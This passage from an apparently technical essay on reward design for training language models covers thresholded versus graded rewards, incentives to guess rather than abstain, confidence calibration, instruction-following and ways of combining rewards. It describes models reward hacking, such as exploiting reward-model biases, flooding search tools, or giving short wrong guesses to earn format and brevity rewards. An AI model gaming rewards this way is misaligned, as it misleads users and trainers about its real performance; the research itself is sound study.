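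Here too, the strength of training changed along with the shape of the reward. A group whose responses all fall into one cluster produces no update, so the clustered reward trains the model less in the same number of steps. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may slow learning. If the raw score does harm mainly late in training, some of the clustered reward's benefit could come from training less, and stopping earlier with the raw score might achieve part of that benefit. Comparing models that had moved equally far from the starting policy would help to separate the effect of shape from that of strength.

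### When fine differences are worth rewarding

The apparent conflict between the box-drawing and reward-model results comes from the different kinds of outcome they measure. A box with an overlap of 0.9 is better than one with 0.8, so a threshold hides differences that people care about. When a reward model gives two good answers slightly different scores, the gap often reflects a bias in the reward model, and a threshold hides that bias from a policy that would otherwise exploit it. With code, the goal was to pass every test, and score differences below that level were a poor guide to how close a program was to a solution.

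Random errors in the score would be much less harmful. If a reward model sometimes scored responses too high and sometimes too low for no consistent reason, the errors would slow learning but tend to cancel over many samples. The effect of a preference for hedging does not cancel, because the same trait is rewarded every time. In the earlier formula, this produces a covariance between the trait and the reward.

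A threshold removes this covariance only if the error is too small to move a response across the threshold. Suppose correct answers score 10, wrong ones score 0 and the threshold is 6. If hedging adds 2 points, it never changes the reward. If it adds 7, a hedged wrong answer passes and earns as much as a correct one. The threshold then makes the error worse, because the raw score would rank the correct answer higher.

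Two further reports fit this account. *Echo-N1* (2025), which describes a model for empathetic conversation, compares continuous and discrete rewards. The continuous reward was the estimated probability that a response was better than a reference answer, which resembles the sigmoid reward of Fu and colleagues. With one type of reward model, the discrete reward gave better results and delayed reward hacking. Empathy is hard to score precisely, so small differences in probability probably meant little.

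*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends graded rewards when the measure is itself the goal, as with box overlap, and warns against them when it is only a proxy. In one of its examples, a search agent was rewarded for how many words its answer shared with the correct one. The graded reward produced useful differences within each group, but the agent flooded its search tools with requests and training collapsed. The reward did not depend on whether evidence supported the answer or on how much the agent searched. This is neglect under a graded reward, but the example alone does not establish that a pass-or-fail reward on the same measure would have prevented it.

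Flattening a reward can also create neglect. Small differences in a reward model's scores may partly reflect real qualities, such as clearer explanations, and clustering the scores may leave those qualities unrewarded within a cluster. A designer can check for this before training by asking people to compare responses with close scores, without showing them the scores. Treating those responses as tied loses little if people's choices match the scores no more often than chance. If people reliably prefer the higher-scoring responses for reasons the designer endorses, the reward should keep rising with the score in that range.

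## What language models lose when only correct answers are rewarded

The usual reward for training a language model to reason is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. People also want the model to admit when it cannot answer, to be realistic about its confidence, to follow instructions about format and to reason in a way they can read. A reward for correct answers leaves out all four. (It also leaves out variety, and the earlier experiments with repeated attempts showed how training can narrow a model's outputs.)

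A linear reward for accuracy would also leave them out. An answer to a single question is either right or wrong, so a linear reward and a pass-or-fail reward are identical. The two rewards differ only when one reward covers several questions.

Suppose the reward depends on a test of 20 questions. The model is certain to answer 16 correctly and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other four. If the reward is the share of correct answers, each guess adds 0.0125 to the expected reward. If the reward is 1 for at least 15 correct answers and 0 otherwise, the model passes without guessing, so answering "I don't know" to the other four doesn't lower its reward. But if the pass mark is 17, the model needs one correct guess, and guessing all four raises its chance of passing from 0 to 68%. The same guesses would add only 0.05 to the expected reward under the linear reward. A threshold can therefore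 weaken or strengthen the incentive to guess, but both kinds of reward can encourage guessing because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer.

### Why guessing earns more than abstaining

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state the argument for guessing in general form. They call a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1 and always scores abstaining 0. Under such a grader, abstaining is never the model's best response, whatever it believes about the right answer, because some answer has at least a small chance of being correct. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, has an expected score of about 1/365. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

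Their remedy is to penalise errors. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t), where t is the confidence that the designer wants a model to have before it answers. If the model's answer is correct with probability p, answering is better than abstaining when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{which holds exactly when } p>t$$

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The preprint gives 2 for t = 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a confidence of two-thirds.) With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be correct has an expected score of 0.2, and one that is 70% likely has an expected score of −0.2.

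A designer can create the same incentive without negative rewards. Adding t/(1−t) to every score and multiplying by 1−t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. This is a positive linear rescaling, so the best policy stays the same. However, setting t too high can hinder training. If a model gets 30% of its answers right and abstaining earns 0.75, its best policy is to abstain every time, and it then gets no practice at answering. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested several rewards for abstaining and found that moderate ones greatly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *TIAR* (2026) reports that a similar three-valued reward from Wei and colleagues lowered hallucination rates by 19.1%.

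A negative reward for wrong answers does not discourage guessing if abstaining receives the same reward. The DAPO team gave −1 for anything other than a correct answer, so "I don't know" received the same reward as a wrong guess. The schedule with −2 for a missing answer and −1 for a wrong one encourages guessing even more, because a model that writes "I don't know" outside the required box scores lower than one that guesses wrong.

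Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on benchmarks, which influence which models developers build. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use binary grading. They suggest stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions, so that one model can adapt to different standards. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

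The argument identifies the best policy but not how far training moves a model towards it. Models also guess before any reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's original training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Training then discourages abstaining because GRPO scores each response relative to the others in its group. Suppose that in a group of 16 responses, four are correct, eight are wrong and four are "I don't know". GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.73 and every other response −0.58, so training makes the honest responses less likely at the same rate as the wrong ones. Abstentions never pass, so by the earlier formula, a strong enough reward eliminates them on any question the model sometimes gets right.

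### Questions that have no answer

This predicts that answering will crowd out abstaining on answerable questions, where abstaining takes the place of an answer that might earn the reward. It does not directly predict what happens on unanswerable questions that never appear in training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested whether the habit of answering carries over to those questions.

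Researchers trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP collection before training and 8% after. Refusals also fell in the other three models.

For comparison, Shi and colleagues repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini had written by deleting or blurring key facts. The reward was still 0 or 1. An answerable problem earned 1 for the correct answer, and an unanswerable one earned 1 for "I don't know". The table shows the results after training:

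| Model | UMWP refusals, standard | UMWP refusals, 10% unanswerable | MATH-500 accuracy, standard | MATH-500 accuracy, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Three of the four models learned to refuse, and the smallest needed 30% of the problems to be unanswerable. Standard training prevented refusals because it didn't reward them, not because its reward was pass-or-fail, since the reward that taught models to refuse was also pass-or-fail.

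In one problem, consecutive integers are written on a blackboard, someone erases one, and the question gives the average of the rest. The unanswerable version omits that the integers start at 1. The model with standard training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The model whose training included unanswerable problems reasoned that many combinations fit and answered that it didn't know.

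The improved reward still encourages guessing on hard questions that do have an answer. If a question has probability u of being unanswerable and the model's best answer has probability p of being correct, refusing earns u on average and answering earns p. When a question is clearly answerable, u is zero, so answering earns more than refusing even at 5% confidence. Kalai and colleagues' penalty would make the model abstain in that case. Shi and colleagues' training therefore teaches a model to notice missing information, but not to admit low confidence.

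It also lowered accuracy on a set of 40 competition problems in all four models, by 3 to 10 percentage points. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and found that about 13% were not correctly modified, so the reward may sometimes have favoured refusing a problem that the model could have solved.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from refusing 9% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, to refusing 99%. Shi and colleagues read this as evidence that the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But their answerable benchmarks contained no ordinary factual questions, so a model that refused every factual question would have done just as well. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses similar training but also rewards the quality of the clarification that a model gives after refusing.

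The loss of refusals on unanswerable questions is drift, because standard training included no such questions and so its reward neither favoured nor penalised refusing them. Refusals probably declined because the model was trained on answerable problems, where refusing always earned less than a correct answer, and it uses the same parameters for both kinds of question.

### Confidence

A model is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. A common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. A reward for correctness depends only on the answer, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that such a reward does not discourage confident errors.

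Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a term for confidence. The model states a number q between 0 and 1 with its answer. Writing a for correctness (1 or 0), the reward is

$$R=a-(q-a)^2$$

The subtracted term is the *Brier score*, which forecasters have used since 1950. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

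The best confidence is therefore q = p. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to be correct. The model can maximize its reward without sacrificing accuracy for calibration.

If the designer subtracted |q − a| instead, the model would be rewarded for extreme confidence, even though this penalty shrinks steadily as q approaches a. The expected penalty would be p(1−q) + (1−p)q, which is linear in q, so the model would do best by stating a confidence of 1 whenever p is above 0.5 and 0 whenever p is below 0.5.

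A logarithmic penalty encourages a model to report its confidence honestly, but it can also give a wrong answer a higher reward than one that might be correct. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, has a reward of 0. For an answer with an even chance of being correct, given with a confidence of 0.5, the reward for correctness averages 0.5 but the penalty is 0.69, so the expected reward is −0.19. With the Brier score, the expected reward for this second answer would be 0.25.

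Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty. One set of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs to make the answers uncertain. Another used 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each model on the kind of question it had trained on and on five or six unfamiliar kinds:

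| Training data and reward | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Accuracy, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
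| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness and confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

Whether the correctness reward led to neglect of calibration depends on the baseline. Compared with the starting model, calibration improved on familiar questions, even though the reward didn't measure it, and got slightly worse on unfamiliar ones. It was much worse on both than with the reward that included confidence.

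Calibration error may have fallen on familiar questions and risen on unfamiliar ones for the same reason. If the HotpotQA model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On both kinds of question, that sum was about 0.93 before training and nearly 1 afterwards. Accuracy on familiar questions rose by 23 percentage points, more than confidence did, so the error shrank. Accuracy on unfamiliar questions barely changed, so the rise in confidence increased the error. After training, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones, though it had been only slightly better before.

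This also looks like drift. In the correctness-only runs, the researchers asked the model for its confidence only when testing it. When they told the HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on unfamiliar questions fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as before training. The model trained on confidence had an error of 0.26 even without that analysis, so the reward made more difference than the prompt.

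*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also found that calibration worsened when Qwen3-8B was trained on correctness with GRPO. On 30 competition problems, with eight attempts at each, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The study found that existing methods for improving calibration lowered the model's accuracy. This can happen despite Damani and colleagues' theorem, which guarantees that the best policy gives up no accuracy but not that training finds that policy.

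*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found poor calibration both before and after training on correctness, which means much of the overconfidence predates the reward. Fine-tuning on confidence, without reinforcement learning, lowered the calibration error from 34.4% to 14.2% on familiar questions and from 46.9% to 25.5% on unfamiliar ones. This fine-tuning made the model less confident overall, but on unfamiliar questions it also made the model slightly worse at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

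### Following instructions

Someone who asks a model to solve a problem may also want the answer in Chinese, in fewer than 500 words or without commas. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three such constraints that a short program can check. (This is a different team from the Fu and colleagues who tested the sigmoid reward.) The benchmark's stricter measure counts a response only if it satisfies every constraint.

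They trained four models on mathematics problems without constraints. One version of each model learned by GRPO from a reward for correct answers. A second also earned 0.1 for using the markers that separate the reasoning from the answer. A third learned without any reward, by imitating long solutions from a stronger reasoning model. The table gives the percentage of responses that satisfied every constraint:

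| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness and format reward | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 9.52 | 10.95 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 10.48 | 14.52 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 8.33 | 7.62 | 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 7.85 | 7.86 | 8.09 |

The correctness reward lowered every model's score, but only Qwen2.5-7B's drop is large enough to mean much. It fell from 67 compliant responses to 44, a little over two standard errors. The other models lost between two and eight responses. All four started with low scores, so most of the gap between their behaviour and what users would want existed before training.

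The small format reward recovered most of what Qwen2.5-7B had lost, although it rewarded only one kind of formatting. With this reward, the model averaged 24.8% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 28.4% when rewarded for correctness alone. The format reward did not clearly benefit the two mathematics models.

Training by imitation lowered compliance in Qwen2.5-7B more than training with the correctness reward did. Imitation uses no reward, so neither the shape of a reward nor what it leaves out can explain that loss. Fu, Gu and colleagues suspect that the length of the reasoning is the cause, because it puts more text between the user's instruction and the final answer.

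They tested this by continuing to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different length limits, giving no reward to responses that exceeded the limit. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.0%, but mathematics accuracy fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, compliance fell to 14.3% and accuracy rose to 39.8%. The changes in compliance are only 8 to 12 responses, but they fit the idea that the reward crowds out compliance by favouring long reasoning, which makes instructions harder to follow.

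Another experiment repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer. Compliance in the larger model, Qwen3-32B, rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, so the model could evidently still follow many of the instructions it had been ignoring. But its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%, which suggests that following the constraints and solving the mathematics compete to some extent.

A linear reward for accuracy would also leave out the constraints, so the loss comes from what the reward omits, but it may not be inevitable. *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores from before and after its first stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 59.0% to 74.0%, while the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, went from 71.7% to 72.0%. Accuracy on obscure factual questions also rose, from 17.8% to 28.2%. Of the scores for general helpfulness,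 one rose by 5.7 points and another fell by 3.8. This stage also rewarded consistent language, so it did not test rewarding correctness alone, but it is a clear case of an ability holding steady without being rewarded.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning first on reasoning and coding, and then on instruction-following. It scored 90.5% on IFEval before the last stage and 94.5% after it, so it could still follow instructions after the earlier stages. Reasoning was outside the main goal of the last stage, but a science benchmark improved by 3.2 points and a mathematics benchmark fell by only 1.2. The two abilities were also complementary in the economic sense. The instruction-following stage worked better after the reasoning stage than without it, because a model has to reason about complicated instructions to satisfy them.

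Instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to reason in, are harder for models to follow. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested several open reasoning models and found that none followed such instructions more than 25% of the time, and that compliance fell on harder problems. It tested the models only after training, so it cannot show that the reward caused the failures. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) reports an edit-based training method that improved compliance in Qwen3-32B while largely preserving its mathematical ability. Training the model to imitate complete reasoning from GPT-5 reduced that ability more, which again suggests that the trade-off depends on the training method.

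### Reasoning that people can read

A model's reasoning can become hard to read when the reward depends on almost nothing about it, as happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek trained it directly from a base model, giving equal weight to a correct answer and to enclosing the reasoning in the required markers. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. DeepSeek suggests that the model mixed languages because the base model had learned mostly from Chinese and English text.

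The mixing clearly falls short of what the developers wanted. It is less certain that it is also a decline from the starting model, because a base model does not naturally write long chains of reasoning to compare with the later ones.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes two remedies added to the next model, so the improvement cannot be credited to the reward alone. Before reinforcement learning, the developers fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They then added the linear reward for the share of words in the target language. In a separate test, this reward slightly lowered task performance, but the developers kept it because people preferred the results.

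Discouraging language mixing slightly lowered performance, which is weak evidence that the loss of readability was crowding out rather than drift. If mixing sometimes helped the model reach the right answer, rewarding correctness would favour it, and readability would be crowded out. If mixing had no effect on correctness, it would be drift, and discouraging it should barely affect performance. The evidence is weak because any additional reward can pull training away from correctness.

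The shape of the correctness reward does not obviously matter here, since a linear reward for accuracy would not depend on language either. The language reward is linear, but it also leaves out most of what makes reasoning readable. Reasoning written entirely in English earns the full language reward even if it skips steps or wanders. The language reward also did not fix the problem for every language. DeepSeek warns that the finished model may reason and respond in English when someone asks a question in a language other than English or Chinese.

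## Rewarding several behaviours at once

A designer can address neglect by rewarding the neglected behaviour as well. If a reward for passing tests makes code unreadable, the designer can add a reward for readability, as Damani and colleagues added one for realistic confidence. But the training algorithm needs a single number for each response, so the designer also has to choose a rule for combining the rewards. The shape of this rule matters too, because some shapes cause the neglect to return.

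### Rules for combining rewards

Suppose a designer scores programs for correctness, R₁, and readability, R₂, each from 0 to 10. The most common way to combine the scores is a *weighted sum*, w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, with fixed weights. A *gate* counts readability only if the program is correct enough. The *minimum* rewards each program by its lower score. A *floor*, or constraint, rules out programs that score below a set level. *Strict priority* maximises correctness and uses readability only to break ties.

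Now suppose the model can write three kinds of program, with correctness and readability scores of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10):

| Rule | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 10 | 8 | 10 | (10, 0) or (0, 10) |
| Gate: 1 + 0.1R₂ if R₁ ≥ 4, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 | (4, 4) |
| Minimum | 0 | 4 | 0 | (4, 4) |
| Floor of 4 on each score | Fails | Passes | Fails | (4, 4) |
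| Strict priority for correctness | 10 | 4 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| Sum, with each score capped at 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | (4, 4) |

No weighted sum of the raw scores selects (4, 4). If correctness has weight w and readability has weight 1 − w, the options (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) earn 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so (10, 0) or (0, 10) always earns 5 or more. On a graph, (4, 4) lies below the straight line between the other two options, and no weighted sum is highest at a point below that line.

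In the earlier coding example, the achievable pairs of correctness and readability form a quarter circle that bulges outward with no dip, so every point on it is best under some choice of weights. A weighted sum with the right weights could therefore produce an even split. The only problem was that a weight of 0.1 for readability was too small.

Under the gate in the table, (4, 4) has the highest reward because correctness earns a flat reward once it reaches 4. If the reward were R₁ alone below the gate and R₁ + R₂ at or above it, the options would earn 10, 8 and 0, and the unreadable program would again earn the most.

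The last row of the table combines saturating rewards, so once correctness reaches its cap, only readability can raise the total. The log-sigmoid reward that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 has a similar effect, but it levels off gradually. Suppose one program beats the reference by 6 points on correctness but falls 2 short on readability, while another beats it by 2 on both. The raw totals are both 4, but the transformed totals are −2.13 and −0.25, so the log-sigmoid reward favours the balanced program. The shape of each reward can therefore determine whether a plain sum protects both behaviours.

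### Each response or the average

A floor can apply to each program's scores or only to the average scores. Suppose the model writes (10, 0) and (0, 10) programs equally often, where the first score is for working and the second is for readability. Its average scores of (5, 5) pass a floor of 4 and look better than (4, 4), even though half of its programs are unreadable and the other half don't work.

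Malerba and Mannion (2021), in *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, set out the two possibilities. If G is the list of total rewards that an agent collects in one episode and u is the combining rule, the designer can maximise either

$$\mathbb{E}[u(G)]\qquad\text{or}\qquad u(\mathbb{E}[G])$$

The two are equal when u is a weighted sum. When u is the minimum, the coin-tossing model scores 0 on the left and 5 on the right.

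The left-hand version is easy to use for a language model that gives one response, because the designer can compute the minimum or the gate for each response and train on the result. It is harder to use for an agent that acts over many steps, because the value of the next step depends on what the agent has already collected. Malerba and Mannion trained agents to gather coloured items in a grid world. Under one of their threshold rules, red items might be worth 5 each, but only once the agent has two, so the first item earns 0 and the second earns 10. The researchers therefore let some agents observe their running totals, and rewarded each step with the change in the combined score.

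A more basic limit applies to rules that combine several expected (average) returns. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that a single ordinary reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can rank all policies in the same order as such a rule only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. The theorem resembles the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 result that, under certain conditions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences.

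The coin toss shows why the minimum fails this test. The smaller of the two averages is 0 for a policy that always writes (10, 0) programs and for one that always writes (0, 10) programs, but it is 5 for an even mixture of the two policies. Under any ordinary reward, the mixture's expected return is halfway between those of the two policies, so it cannot be higher than both.

A weighted sum also cannot give correctness strict priority, however large its weight. If the pass rate has a weight of 1,000, a policy whose pass rate falls by 0.001 loses 1 point, but its total reward still rises if its readability improves by 2 points. Skalse and Abate prove similar results for floors and for counting how many thresholds a policy meets, except in trivial cases such as a floor that every policy already meets.

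The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. If the designer cares only about which policy is best, some ordinary reward can make almost any policy optimal, provided that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate ask for the full ranking because training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. Their result does not rule out a gate or a minimum that the designer computes for each response of a language model, because the whole response is then one action and the combined score is an ordinary reward.

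### The case against a single number

Some researchers think that agents should not learn from a single number. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) responds to a 2021 paper in which David Silver and three co-authors proposed that maximising a reward is enough to produce every ability associated with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues object that a weighted sum cannot select solutions in a dip, like (4, 4), and that a single number cannot represent strict priority.

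They also object that one number fixes the trade-off in advance. Suppose a self-driving car learns from a reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. If the price of fuel rises sharply, its engineers have to change the weights and train it again. A car that learned from four separate rewards could prepare policies for different weightings in advance and switch immediately. Separate rewards would also help engineers identify which trade-off led to a bad decision.

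Silver and his co-authors, as quoted by Vamplew and colleagues, hold that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases, which a solution to the general problem would also cover. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with only one entry.

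The claim about risk is too strong for tasks with many steps. Economists usually represent caution as a curved function of return, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward can turn an agent's return into such a function of its original return when the discount factor is at least 0.5. For a model that gives one response, however, the objection about dips applies to weighted sums but not to every single number, since taking the minimum also gives a single number.

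Summing the scores loses information, which is a problem in both settings. A total of 8 could come from scores of 4 and 4 or from scores of 8 and 0, and an algorithm that receives only the total has to treat them alike. This matters for GRPO even when the designer is satisfied with a weighted sum.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

GRPO with several rewards usually adds them up and then divides by the spread of the totals. A reward that varies widely among the sampled responses therefore has more influence than one that varies little. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a formula for this in large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

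$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i,A)=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98. Training then depends almost entirely on the more variable one.

The shape of each reward affects its spread. A pass-or-fail reward for correctness has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the programs pass. A linear score for readability that stays between 0.4 and 0.6 has a standard deviation of at most 0.1. If a designer adds the two with equal weights, correctness has at least five times as much influence as readability.

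Ichihara and colleagues trained three language models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was an automatic score for accuracy, and the other was an automatic score for readability, which varied more. They compared GRPO with their own method, MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its own spread before adding:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, MO-GRPO | Readability before | Readability, GRPO | Readability, MO-GRPO |
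|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Qwen | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Llama | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in every model. In one example, the Llama model "translated" a sentence into simple English. The output contained no difficult Japanese words, so it scored 0.99 for readability.

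GRPO damaged overall quality less consistently. GPT-4o-mini rated the GRPO translations better than those of the starting models in 66% of cases for Sarashina and 53% for Qwen, but only 36% for Llama. With MO-GRPO, the figures were 77%, 89% and 69%. MO-GRPO hardly changed the readability of the Qwen and Llama translations, so its main benefit for those models was preventing the loss of accuracy.

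A behaviour whose reward has so little influence can decline much like an unrewarded one. This decline isn't neglect as defined earlier, because the reward still increases with accuracy.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward separately, and then rescale the combined advantages across the whole batch. They argue that GRPO loses information by normalising only the total reward. Suppose a model gives two answers, and each can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns only the format reward, the totals are 0 and 1. If the better answer is also correct, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases, so it reinforces a well-formatted wrong answer as strongly as a well-formatted correct one. Normalising the rewards separately gives advantages of ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the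 second. These figures use the sample standard deviation, which is larger than the version used earlier.

With equal weights, the method does not separate three answers with equal totals when two of them earn only one reward and the third earns only the other, although Liu and colleagues claim that it does. Each answer earns exactly one of the two rewards, so its normalised values cancel out and all three advantages are zero, as they are under GRPO.

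Liu and colleagues found that GDPO did better than GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. When they trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit, the correctness score began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. A model of 1.5 billion parameters was up to 6.3% more accurate on a mathematics competition with GDPO than with GRPO, and more of its responses stayed short.

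### When the added reward is easier

Giving rewards equal influence does not solve the problem if one is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues found that a model often maximises the easier reward whatever weights the designer chooses, and they recommend a gate in such cases.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *QuarkMedSearch*, while training a search agent for Chinese medical questions. The agent searches the web, reads pages and gives an answer, often after more than 20 steps. In one version of the training, they added a small reward for the correct output format to the reward for a correct answer. The format score rose steadily, but the correctness score fluctuated without improving. According to Lin and colleagues, the agent learned to give an answer, even a wrong one, before it ran out of space, because this earned the format reward.

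They then replaced the sum with a gate:

$$R=\begin{cases}1.0 & \text{correct answer, correct format}\\ 0.8 & \text{correct answer, wrong format}\\ 0 & \text{wrong answer}\end{cases}$$

With the gate, correctness and format improved together. The evidence is a single pair of training curves, but the rewards measured the same things in both runs and differed in how they were combined.

An easy reward does not always have this effect. DeepSeek's R1-Zero became far more accurate even though its reward weighted format and correctness equally. Putting reasoning between markers hardly interferes with solving a problem, and once every answer has the right format, the format reward no longer varies and stops affecting the updates. The medical agent, by contrast, could secure the format reward by abandoning a search that might have led to the right answer.

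Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analysed this conflict with a simple model in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. (This is not the team of Li and colleagues who studied partial credit for code.) Suppose a language model can either guess or work through a problem. A guess is always short and has a 10% chance of being correct. A worked answer has a 91% chance of being correct and a 10% chance of being short. If correctness and brevity each earn 1, a guess earns 1.1 on average and a worked answer earns 1.01, so guessing earns more even though guesses are usually wrong.

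In general, let η be the chance that a response satisfies both rewards, and let ρ be the chance that a worked answer is correct in the remaining cases. With a plain sum, the advantage of guessing is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$$

This is positive unless the two rewards always go together or the worked answer never fails. Li, Woo and colleagues prove that, when it is positive, a model trained with an idealised version of GRPO ends up guessing every time, even if it mostly works through problems at first. The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives some credit for earning just one of them.

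Gating the brevity reward on correctness reverses the outcome. Suppose a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns nothing. The guess then earns 0.10 and the worked answer about 0.51. In this simple model, the worked answer would also earn more under a weighted sum with 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, at 0.83 against 0.19 for the guess.

The weights were much less reliable in real training. Li, Woo and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems with a reward for correctness and another for responses under 200 tokens:

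| Combining rule | Solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens | Responses both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Sum with equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| Sum with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Minimum | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Constraint with an adjustable penalty | 22.2% | 9 | 20.6% |
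| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 | 20.2% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Every combination except the gate led to bare guesses of about nine tokens. Under equal weights, this may be close to the best policy, since a guess earns 1 for brevity and about 0.2 for correctness. It clearly isn't under weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity. The guessing model then earns about 0.28, while the model trained with the gate would earn at least 0.33, because a third of its responses were both correct and short. The gate-trained model would also score higher under the minimum, with 0.33 against 0.21. In both cases, training failed to find a policy that would have earned more reward.

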